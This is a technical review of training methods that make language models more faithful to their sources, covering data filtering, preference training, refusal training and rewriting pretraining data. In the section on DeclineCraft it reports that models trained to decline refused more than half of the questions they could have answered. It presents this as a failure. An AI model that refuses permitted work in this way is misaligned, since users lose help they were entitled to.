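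The models also learned some general caution. After training on probe-filtered plot summaries, Mistral scored 68.6 per cent on biographies, although this training included none, but it also refused 45 per cent of them.

### Selecting whole examples with NOVA

Deleting claims shortens the targets. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes NOVA, a method that selects whole examples and leaves their targets intact. The student model first generates ten responses to each instruction, and NOVA calculates two measures from them.

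The first is how much the responses differ from one another. NOVA represents each response by the hidden state of its last token and calculates

F_instruction = ½ log det Σ + constant

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the ten hidden states, which describes how they spread out. A high value means the responses vary widely, a sign that the student doesn't know the subject. (With only ten responses and thousands of dimensions, the determinant is exactly zero, so the formula needs a small correction before anyone can use it.)

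The second, F_response, is how well the target fits what the student would say. An entailment model groups the student's responses that imply each other and finds the group closest in meaning to the target. If that group contains seven of the ten responses, F_response is 0.7. Familiarity is F_response divided by F_instruction.

NOVA also ranks the examples with a separate quality model, averages the two rankings and keeps the top few per cent. The table shows what each part contributed when Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a general set of instructions answered by GPT-4. The FActScores are for biographies the model wrote without a source, and MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions.

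| Training data | FActScore (%) | MT-Bench (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting by quality alone achieved little, so familiarity matters, but selecting by familiarity alone badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The gain didn't come from saying less, since NOVA's biographies contained slightly more claims than those of the model trained on all the data, and neither model refused any requests.

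Si and colleagues didn't test a random 5 per cent of the data, but they did test Nuggets, which selects examples that help a model with other tasks when included in the prompt. Nuggets reached 47.2 per cent without measuring familiarity, so part of NOVA's gain could come from training on any small, well-chosen set.

### Changing only the share of known claims

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) tested more directly whether unknown claims cause hallucination. They asked the student questions instead of reading its hidden states. GPT-5 mini wrote five questions for each claim in a target, and the student, Qwen 3 4B, answered each one twice without a source. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it.

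In the main method, GPT-5 mini then rewrote the targets to leave out the unknown claims. On 500 biographies, 56 per cent of claims were supported after training on the rewritten targets, compared with 36 per cent after training on the originals. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

They then varied the share of known claims among those that required knowledge, while holding fixed the prompts, the number of ordinary targets and the number of refusals in the training data. The table gives the results for the same 500 people. The supported share excludes refusals.

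| Known claims in training (%) | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

Raising the proportion of known claims from none to half made no real difference to the supported share. All of the improvement came from removing the remaining unknown claims, which suggests that a loose familiarity filter may achieve very little. The pattern was the same on a broader set of 500 subjects, where the supported share was 84.7 per cent when all the claims were known, and 78.7 and 79.0 per cent in the other two conditions.

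All three models had 302 refusals in their training data, but only the first refused often. If the other training targets also contain facts the student doesn't know, refusals no longer separate what it knows from what it doesn't. Kang and colleagues saw something similar when they assigned "I don't know" labels at random.

Some of the gain in the supported share comes from skipping people who are hard to describe accurately. Becker and colleagues' main method produced a model that refused to describe some people, and the ordinarily trained model hallucinated about nearly all of them. Refusing is useful in these cases, but it isn't the same as describing those people more accurately.

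Testing every claim this way also takes a lot of compute. Dang and colleagues proposed adding known examples late in training partly to avoid filtering a whole training set.

### When the source contains new facts

A manual or a patient's record contains facts that no model could have learned in advance, and a grounded model has to report them. Suppose a developer applies a familiarity filter to the invented answer about the sleep timer and doesn't give the student the passage. If the answer correctly states the limit as 180 minutes, the filter may still reject this faithful claim, because nothing in the student's training favors 180 over 240. It would probably keep the remark about electricity in standby, which is common knowledge, even though the remark is an extrinsic hallucination.

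Showing the student the passage would avoid this, but the filter would then mostly measure whether the passage supports the claim. Becker and colleagues handle the problem by testing only claims that the prompt doesn't supply, so the filter would keep the 180-minute figure if the manual were in the prompt. All their tests were closed-book, though, so they don't show how well the rule works with long documents.

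Keeping only familiar examples could do harm even if every claim in them is faithful, because the student can answer correctly without reading a passage that repeats what it already knows. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, studied this effect by fine-tuning models from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families on general instruction data and testing them on passages that contradicted what they had learned. During fine-tuning, the models' reliance on the passage rose at first and then fell, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

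Goyal and colleagues explain this by dividing the examples that include a passage into those whose passage contains information the model lacks and those whose passage repeats what it already knows. The first kind have a high loss early on, so training directs the model's attention towards the passage. Once the model has learned them, it can reduce its loss further on the second kind by recalling the answers from memory, and its attention moves away from the passage. The decline appeared even when they trained only on the roughly 30 per cent of Alpaca examples that include a passage. For grounded tasks, they suggest removing the second kind, which a familiarity filter would favour.

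Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked eight models to retrieve it. Most did worse after instruction tuning, although the losses were often small. These models did better without the formatting that marks the user's text, so they hadn't lost the ability to find the sentence. Wang and colleagues think the models had learned to pay less attention to the user's text, partly from training examples they could answer from memory.

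Their remedy keeps all the data. They measured how much a model attended to the user's text while producing each target, and added a marker to the prompts where attention was highest. Models trained this way and given the marker at test time did better than ordinarily trained ones on tasks that depend on a supplied text. Examples with such high attention to the user's text were rare in common instruction datasets.

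Other researchers train on passages that contradict what the student knows. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) warns that too many familiar answers teach a model to ignore retrieved text, and adds contradictory passages to its training data to counter this. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built 99,094 examples by replacing the names that answer a question with other names of the same type. A passage might credit a famous novel to the wrong author, and the target answer would repeat the error. Such answers are faithful to the passage but factually wrong, and a familiarity filter should reject nearly all of them. The benefit may be narrow, since Goyal and colleagues found that question-answering examples with swapped names helped only with similar questions.

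NOVA comes closest to testing a familiarity filter on a grounded task. Si and colleagues gave their models retrieved passages and questions from four public datasets. Training on the top 5 per cent of Alpaca, an earlier version of the same instructions, raised the average score from 39.9 to 44.8. But the judge checked the answers against the datasets' reference answers, not the passages. These are general-knowledge questions, so a model could get full marks by answering from memory without using the passage.

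As Si and colleagues increased the share of Alpaca they kept from 5 to 10 and then 15 per cent, accuracy scores for biographies fell from 50.3 to 46.8 and 45.9, while scores for questions with passages rose from 44.8 to 47.0 and 48.4. This would be expected if less familiar examples harm recall but help a model use a source. However, competing selection methods also improved on the passage questions with more Alpaca data, and NOVA showed no such rise on Alpaca-GPT4, so the rise may instead come from the amount of data.

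None of these researchers compared students trained on familiar and unfamiliar answers that were equally well supported by their passages. Until someone does, checking claims against the source is the safer choice for a grounded task. A developer who forbids all additions to the source then has nothing left to filter by familiarity. If true background remarks are allowed, the developer could apply the familiarity filter only to those remarks, keeping the comment about standby power only if the student already knows it.

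## Using rejected examples: correction, contrast and abstention

When a filter drops a flawed answer, the developer also loses a record of what the model gets wrong. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles and conversations, then had GPT-4o mark the words that the source didn't support. It marked something in 43 per cent of the 111,897 summaries, and a strict filter would drop every marked summary. But in the flawed summaries that Llama 3.1 8B wrote of CNN/Daily Mail articles, GPT-4o marked only 8 per cent of the tokens.

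Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining examples doesn't target these mistakes. A target that correctly gives the sleep timer's limit as 180 minutes doesn't show which wrong number the student tends to write, but a rejected answer with "240" does. The developer can correct that answer or train the student to avoid it. If the passage doesn't answer the question, the developer can replace the answer with a refusal.

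### Rewriting flawed targets

Adams and colleagues preferred rewriting to filtering for hospital records, and *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes how they did it. Today a developer would probably prompt a large model to correct each sentence. In 2022 they trained a small one, BART, for the job. They had no flawed sentences with matching corrections, so they made some by damaging good sentences:

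1. They took the 417,318 sentences in the doctors' descriptions that passed an automatic test of support, and matched each with a few sentences from the earlier notes.
2. A version of BART corrupted each sentence by swapping medical terms for related ones and filling in a deleted stretch of text. The results were fluent but unsupported.
3. The revision model received a corrupted sentence with the matching notes and learned to restore the original. It also learned to give corrupted versions a low probability.
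4. The trained model wrote ten revisions of each of the 595,300 unsupported sentences, and an automatic score picked the one closest in meaning to the notes, with a penalty for copying.

The table compares summarisers trained on each version of the data. Coverage is the share of supported medical terms in the doctor's description that also appear in the summary. The last three columns show one clinician's ratings, from 1 to 5, of summaries for ten patients.

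| Training data | Unsupported medical terms (%) | Coverage (%) | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 48.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Filtered | 18.4 | 46.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Revised | 5.6 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Revision beat filtering on everything except coherence, which probably suffered because the model revised each sentence separately. Consistency improved much less in the clinician's judgement than by the count of medical terms, which favours the revised data because it uses the same matching rules that decided which sentences to revise. A cruder method, replacing each unsupported sentence with the most similar sentence from the notes, also cut unsupported terms to 5.4 per cent, though with lower coverage.

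The paper's example shows an error that the matching rules can miss. A doctor wrote that a patient received two cough medicines, which the corresponding notes don't mention. The revised sentence says that she had a cough and was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she arrived on the ward. Both terms appear in the notes, but according to the notes, staff seem to have taken her off BiPAP before the transfer, so the revision appears to have replaced an extrinsic hallucination with an intrinsic one.

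### Training against marked words

Huang and colleagues kept the flawed summaries and trained the models to avoid the marked words. They compared three methods, each weighting the flawed summaries by ε and the faithful ones by 1 − ε.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual loss for each marked token, adding ε log p, where p is the token's probability. Unlikelihood training adds −ε log(1 − p) instead. Both terms fall as the token becomes less probable.

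Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training behave very differently once a token is already improbable. Suppose GPT-4o marks "240" and the student gives it a probability of 0.05. Lowering this to 0.001 takes log p from −3.0 to −6.9. Because log p has no lower bound, gradient ascent keeps reducing the probability even when the student would almost never write the token. The unlikelihood term falls from 0.05 to 0.001 and can then fall very little further. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only with an ε of about 0.01, and larger values could leave a model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped with an ε of 0.7.

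Task-vector negation works on the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes one copy on faithful summaries and another on hallucinated ones, then combines the changes:

θ = θ₀ + (1 − ε)τ_faithful − ετ_hallucinated

Here θ₀ is the original weights and each τ is the change fine-tuning made to them. The final model moves towards the faithful copy and away from the hallucinating one.

The table shows the results on SAMSum, a set of everyday chat conversations. GPT-4o scored the summaries for consistency with the conversations, and higher scores are better.

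| Student | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task-vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

The first column shows the results of a plain filter, so the other columns show what the rejected summaries add. Unlikelihood training raised every student's score by 0.13 to 0.17 points. Task-vector negation did slightly better for the two larger students but made the smallest slightly worse. GPT-4o both marked the errors and scored the results, which could inflate the gains, but a separate checker, AlignScore, also gave higher scores in all 12 cases. No human raters scored the results.

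In one of the conversations, Robert offers to pick up balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. After gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, the summary correctly said that he requested it. After task-vector negation, the summary said that Pam had provided the address and that Robert would also help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

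### Preference pairs

Preference training needs no marks on individual words. Each example has an input x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. For faithfulness, the chosen answer might give the sleep timer's limit as 180 minutes and the rejected one as 240. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β log [ p(y_c | x) / p₀(y_c | x) ] − β log [ p(y_r | x) / p₀(y_r | x) ] )

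where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, β is a scaling factor, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41 if the chosen answer becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. It also falls to 0.41 if the chosen answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. The DPO loss depends only on the chosen answer's ratio divided by the rejected one's, so a model can lower its loss while becoming less likely to write the good answer. Some developers therefore add the ordinary loss on the chosen answer.

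Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made their pairs by replacing names and numbers in reference summaries with similar but false ones. Llama 3.1 8B then paraphrased some of the sentences and added unsupported details. Each pair used the original summary as the chosen answer and the altered version as the rejected answer.

They tested this on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and calculated the share that the article supported.

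| Parameters | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on reference summaries | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO helps small models most. The evidence is weak, because the gains over ordinary fine-tuning are no larger than the spread they report for the DPO scores (0.04 for the smallest model and 0.02 for the next). The larger models also had little room to improve on this measure, because even summaries that people had labelled free of hallucination averaged only 0.97.

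How much the rejected summaries were altered also mattered. When they contained only false names and numbers, the smallest model scored 0.71, below the 0.73 reported in the same comparison for training without rejected summaries. Adding a few unsupported details raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting half or more of the summary brought it back to 0.71. Using three rejected summaries for each chosen one didn't help.

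### When artificial errors teach the wrong lesson

A model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which may not be faithfulness. If the damaged summaries are always longer because a program added details, the model can lower its loss by preferring short summaries, without using the source. In TrueBrief, Llama paraphrased parts of the rejected summaries but none of the chosen ones, so the model could also learn to avoid Llama's wording. Lakara and colleagues warn that uncontrolled damage can lead a model to learn the style of the chosen summaries instead of their faithfulness.

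Artificial errors may also be ones the model would never make. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that artificial errors often don't match real ones, which vary between subjects. DPO starts with the same loss on every pair, so an absurd error initially counts as much as a common one.

Developers can reduce these problems by choosing pairs that differ in little besides faithfulness. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a paper on extracting shared and conflicting information from pairs of texts, took rejected answers from a weaker model where possible and left out those that differed too much in size from the correct answer. When there was no suitable error, the researchers made one using wrong items from the same two texts. They replaced items more often than they added or omitted them, because replacement makes length less of a clue to which answer is correct. In *Optimising Factual Consistency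 in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), a summariser learned little from pairs of dissimilar summaries, while similar pairs helped it focus on small factual differences.

Another approach is to make the same answer right in one case and wrong in another. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) points out that a rejected answer may suit a different prompt, and adds pairs with the preference reversed. The paper isn't specifically about faithfulness, but the idea applies there too. The answer "240 minutes" could be the rejected answer for one television's manual and the chosen answer for another's. A model that always preferred one number would get half of these pairs wrong, so a model would have to use the manual to get them all right.

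### Learning from the model's own errors

Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, avoided artificial errors by using one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for every step. The model wrote several one-sentence summaries of each document, split them into atomic claims and checked each claim against the document. It then corrected any summary with an unsupported claim, making as few changes as possible.

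The rejected answer was the original summary with the largest share of unsupported claims. The chosen answer was the corrected version of the flawed summary that had the smallest share. Hu and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO and added the ordinary loss on the chosen summary. The table gives scores from MiniCheck, which was not used to make the data.

| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum |
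|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Correcting each summary when the model is used | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.470 |
| DPO on original summaries, without correction | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on corrected summaries | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.498 |
| DPO on original and corrected summaries | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected summaries gave 50 to 70 per cent of the full gain. The rest came from preference training with the flawed summaries. This is some of the clearest evidence that rejected examples are worth keeping.

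Six people also compared summaries of 80 XSum articles generated by the model before and after DPO. They found the trained model's summary more faithful in 24 per cent of cases and less faithful in 1 per cent. The rest were ties, which included cases where both summaries had errors. Overall quality stayed about the same.

In another example, a Wikinews article reports that a candidate to lead the Organization of American States claimed 17 of the 18 votes he needed to win. The original model wrote that 17 out of 18 member states supported him, although the organisation has 34 members. It kept the mistake when asked to correct its summary, but the model trained on pairs got it right.

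The method depends on the model's ability to find its own errors. The 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen became much less faithful after training on their own corrections, while the 3-billion-parameter version improved. TrueBrief's smallest models didn't have this problem, perhaps because a program inserted the errors, so there was never any doubt about which summary was flawed.

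An outside checker can do this job for a small model. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, returned to the patient summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues had studied. Llama 3.1 8B revised its own summaries after a tool that recognises medical terms had flagged the unsupported ones. The originals and revisions then became pairs for DPO. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary counted the hallucinations:

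| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| DPO on original and revised summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on the doctors' summaries nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, as expected given how much unsupported content those summaries contained. DPO halved the number, but only by reducing unsupported statements. A tool that checks for missing medical terms can easily miss an incorrect sentence that uses the right terms. Seethakantha and colleagues didn't train a model on the revised summaries alone, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the preference pairs.

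### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Most of the rejected answers discussed so far came from a model misreading its source or adding to it. A model can also ignore the source and answer from memory, which is hard to notice when the two agree. Faithfulness-QA swaps names in the source so that it disagrees with what the model remembers.

Ju and colleagues started with 174,640 questions and passages from two public datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program looked for the answer among the names, dates and numbers in the passage and drew a replacement from a bank of 76,953. The process used no language model to write text and took about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. It succeeded for 57 per cent of the questions. It usually failed because the answer was a description or a common noun, so a model trained on this data would get little practice with longer answers.

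Each example keeps the original answer alongside the new one, so a developer could use the new answer as the chosen response and the original, which the model may remember, as the rejected one. Both answers are short and of the same type, so it is hard to tell them apart by style.

Some of the altered passages make little sense, such as one in which the singer David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois". In another published example, the target gives Sri Lanka as the country that uses the rufiyaa, but the altered passage, as printed, still names the Maldives. Training on that example would teach a model to contradict its source. Ju and colleagues found no faults in the 200 examples they checked, but those all came from SQuAD, and the Sri Lanka example comes from TriviaQA. They haven't trained a model on the data, so its effect on faithfulness is unknown.

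### Training models to decline

If a passage doesn't answer a question, the developer can keep both and make the target a refusal, as Lewis and colleagues did with their mismatched television questions. R-tuning, one of the methods described in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), instead makes a refusal the target for questions that the model gets wrong. For a strictly grounded task, the target should depend on whether the passage contains the answer. Otherwise the model learns to refuse questions that the passage answers.

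The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also needs tuning. With too few, the banking assistant that Katerenchuk and colleagues built gave plausible but unsupported answers. With more than 26 per cent, it refused many questions it could have answered from the passages. Even at their preferred 22 per cent, it scored 0.936 on a measure that combines correct answers with willingness to answer, down from 0.964 before fine-tuning.

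*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) shows how severe excessive refusal can be. It uses 700 questions about the game Minecraft that an archive of its wiki could answer, and 300 about features added later. It tests two models trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches models to cite passages and to refuse when the passages don't help. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and Bhardwaj, 2024) introduced the method.

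| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined, before → after (%) | Answerable questions attempted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.7 → 89.3 | 43.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 57.0 → 89.7 | 42.7 |

After training, both models refused more than half of the questions they should have answered. Poor retrieval can explain only a small part of this, since the benchmark's standard search finds the right passage for 91 per cent of the answerable questions.

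The wording of a refusal also matters. Asked about copper horse armor, which the game's makers added after the archive's cut-off, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, so it would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error, because a missing page doesn't prove the item is missing from the game. Refusals in the training data should say that the passages don't contain the information.

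Refusal can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They advise developers to keep the instruction in the system message.

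### What each method requires

| Method | Checker | Stronger model | Marked words | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting targets | Finds flawed sentences and ranks revisions | No | No | Corrupted sentences and ten revisions per flawed sentence |
| Training against marked words | GPT-4o | Yes, as the checker | Yes | None beyond the original pool |
| DPO with inserted errors | No | Llama 3.1 8B, to write the errors | No | A damaged copy of each summary |
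| DPO with self-correction | The student itself | No | No | Several summaries, checks and corrections per document |
| Swapped names | No | No | No | None |
| Unanswerable questions | Confirms that the passage lacks the answer | No | No | None, if the refusals use fixed wording |

Rejected examples can be made by inserting errors into existing summaries, but this works without a checker only when the original summaries are faithful. If the summaries are the opening lines of BBC articles, many of the chosen answers would also contain hallucinations.

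A developer who already filters with a checker that marks individual words can try unlikelihood training with little extra computation. Self-correction takes much more, but it suits a developer who has a capable student model, plenty of documents and no access to a stronger model. Neither approach has been compared with filtering on the same budget. Huang and colleagues' baseline dropped the rejected summaries without replacing them, whereas a developer could use the budget to generate and check replacements.

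## Rewriting documents faithfully for pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text. Developers used to take most of this text straight from web pages. Many now have a model rewrite the pages first, presenting the same content in new words, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good human writing. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, note that training on the same pages brings little further benefit after about four passes.

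Rewriting can also make poor pages useful for training. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-first model whose developers had Qwen3-8B turn 84 billion tokens of text with little educational value into textbook passages and blog posts. Models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on better original pages. The largest projects rewrite far more text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens.

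### Errors with no source in view

In fine-tuning, an unsupported target appears beside its source and teaches the model to depart from it. A rewrite in pretraining appears without its source, so an unfaithful one harms factuality first. Suppose a web page gives the longest delay on a television's sleep timer as 180 minutes and the rewriting model changes it to 240. The model trained on the rewrite can't compare it with the original page. It learns that "240" is likely to follow the name of that television, and may later state it as a fact.

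Atmakuru and Goyal showed that models can store their own false statements in this way during reinforcement learning, and that the effect is strongest for statements about the hardest questions. *HALoGEN* (2025) traces false statements back to pretraining data and has a category for errors that were already there. This category includes true statements that lose their meaning out of context. Rewriting a document as separate questions and answers makes this a particular risk. For example, "The longest delay is 180 minutes" is faithful to the manual but misleading if neither the question nor the answer names the television.

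Faithful rewriting can't remove all such errors. It keeps any mistakes in the original page, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that pretraining produces errors even when the data contains none. For instance, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

### How SynPro trains the rewriting model

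Yu and Xiong call their method SynPro. The model that rewrites the documents, called the generator, starts as OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. It performs two operations, rephrasing and reformatting. Rephrasing changes the wording and removes unwanted text such as menus and adverts. Reformatting turns a document into up to eight question-answer pairs.

Prompting a small model to do this faithfully isn't enough, so they trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward for a rewrite is

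R = R_quality + R_faithful + 3 R_influence

R_quality comes from DataMan, a small model that rates text on criteria such as coherence and focus. R_faithful is 1 or 0. A rephrased document scores 1 only if its BERTScore against the original is at least 0.65, it keeps the original's structure, and it is no more than 1.25 times as long. A reformatted document scores 1 if a judge model classifies it as supported by the original. The judge is Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and was 95 per cent accurate on validation data.

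R_influence favours text that the model being pretrained can still learn from. Yu and Xiong briefly train that model on a separate reference set and measure how much its loss on the rewrite falls. A large fall suggests that training on the rewrite would also lower the model's loss on the reference set.

The whole process runs in a loop:

1. Pretrain the model on the original documents and their rewrites until it stops improving on the reference set.
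2. Update the generator, using the current model to calculate R_influence.
3. Rewrite all the documents again, add the results to the training data and return to the first step.

This took three rounds in their experiments. Earlier, Dankers and Raunak's Adaptive-SeqKD improved a translation teacher before the teacher generated targets, but it didn't use a reward for faithfulness.

### Faithfulness on 1,000 new documents

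Yu and Xiong compared three versions of the generator on 1,000 documents that weren't in its training data. They also pretrained a 400-million-parameter model on each version's rewrites of 0.8 billion tokens of web text. The last column shows each model's average accuracy on nine tests of common sense, language and general knowledge.

| Generator | Reformatted outputs judged faithful (%) | BERTScore of rephrased documents | Accuracy of pretrained model (%) |
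|---|---|---|---|
| None, original documents repeated | – | – | 46.8 |
| Untrained | 34.8 | 0.68 | 48.5 |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0 | 0.52 | 48.5 |
| Trained with all three rewards | 96.1 | 0.75 | 50.3 |
| None, many more original documents | – | – | 51.2 |

The improvement in faithfulness is too large to be a measurement artefact, but the figure of 96.1 per cent is less certain than it looks. The judge that scored the outputs also supplied the training reward, and its 5 per cent error rate is larger than the 3.9 per cent of outputs it rejected. As an independent check, Yu and Xiong compared the names in each reformatted output with those in its source. This check showed a much smaller gap, with 76 per cent of the trained generator's outputs scoring above 80 per cent, compared with 62 per cent of the untrained generator's.

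The rephrased documents can contain errors that barely lower their BERTScore. In a published example, an article on exam nerves tells readers to imagine "missing problems" on a test and staying calm. The trained generator's version tells them to imagine "bypassing difficult problems", which is different advice.

Rewriting with all three rewards closed 79 per cent of the gap between repeating the original documents and training on many more of them, compared with 39 per cent without the faithfulness reward. Larger models also improved. With 2 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 54.5 to 58.6 per cent, slightly above the 57.8 per cent of a model trained on the same number of tokens of original text without the limit on the number of documents.

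The faithfulness reward may help mainly by keeping the rewrites as varied as the original web pages. The separate test scores don't fit well with the idea that it helps by keeping false facts out of the model. Removing the reward lowered the average score by 2.8 points on the four tests of common sense, but by only 0.9 on the three tests of world knowledge. The untrained generator and the one trained without the faithfulness reward also produced equally accurate models, although one of these generators was 20 points more faithful at reformatting. That generator was worse at rephrasing, which may have cancelled out the difference.

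In the earlier *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a generator only to rephrase. Its rewrites supported 95 per cent of the key points in the original documents. This score falls when a rewrite omits or contradicts a key point, but not when it adds an invented sentence. Yu and Xiong didn't try training without a quality reward, because the generator would have learned to copy.

### Training the generator or discarding its failures

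The alternative to SynPro is to let an untrained generator write freely and discard the outputs that a judge rejects. Nobody has compared the two on the same documents, but SynPro's figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that 34.8 per cent of the untrained generator's outputs are faithful and that the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of both faithful and unfaithful outputs. It applies these rates to every rewrite and uses the computing time that Yu and Xiong report for the 400-million-parameter model.

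| | Generate freely and discard | Train the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs needed to keep 1,000 | About 2,750 | 1,000 |
| Hours on an H100 chip | About 91, plus checking | 59 (26 for training, 33 for generation) |
| Unfaithful outputs left | About 9% | 3.9%, by the judge's count |

Training the generator is better than discarding on all three rows, and its advantage grows with the amount of text. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, generation took 89 hours, but training the generator still took only 29. Discarding also loses the content of documents that are hard to rewrite, unless the developer retries them.

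Filtering would be the simpler choice if the untrained generator were better. If 90 per cent of its outputs were already faithful, the same judge would keep 86 per cent of them, and fewer than 1 per cent of those kept would be unfaithful. Reinforcement learning also leaves different kinds of errors than filtering does, because it can teach the generator to make more of the mistakes that the judge misses. Filtering the trained generator's outputs with the same judge would then help little.

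Many developers use neither a reward nor a filter for faithfulness. Niklaus and colleagues, for example, made 486 billion tokens by prompting a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which took about 14,700 hours on H100 chips. Models trained on this data did better on their tests than models trained on ordinary web text. When documents were turned into mathematics problems, only 68 per cent of the generator's outputs had a complete solution, compared with all of those from a Qwen model of the same size. Yet the less reliable generator produced better training data, probably because its outputs were more varied. Good test scores from models trained on rewritten text are therefore poor evidence that the text is accurate.

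### SYNTH and its Wikipedia passages

SYNTH, which *It's All Training* (2026) describes, replaces web text altogether. The researchers, most of them at the company PleIAs, generated nearly 80 billion tokens from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They made the question-answering part, which is meant to teach facts, as follows:

1. They divided the articles into passages.
2. A fine-tuned model wrote about 100 questions for each passage, varying the type, difficulty, language and intended reader.
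3. A search found the most similar other passage in the collection.
4. A second model read the question and both passages, then wrote out some reasoning and an answer.

The student trains on the question, reasoning and answer. For a fifth of the questions, including absurd and ambiguous ones, the target is a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Other parts of SYNTH include the retrieved passages and train the student to cite them.

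Each answer therefore has a known source passage, but the recipe relies on the second model to follow that passage. *It's All Training* does not report how many answers the passages support.

To test factual precision, the researchers asked models about 500 subjects from the training articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the answers into claims and marked each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number supported or contradicted. The Baguettotron models are the ones trained on SYNTH.

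| Model | Training tokens | Precision (%) | Supported share of all claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 trillion | 61.8 | 26.6 |
| Baguettotron-350M | 200 billion | 65.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 65.7 | 31.6 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 5 trillion | 77.4 | 29.5 |
| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 79.3 | 41.7 |
| OLMoE (7 billion, 1 billion active) | 5.1 trillion | 82.6 | 33.4 |
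| Baguettotron-MoE (13 billion, 1 billion active) | 50 billion | 81.7 | 46.3 |

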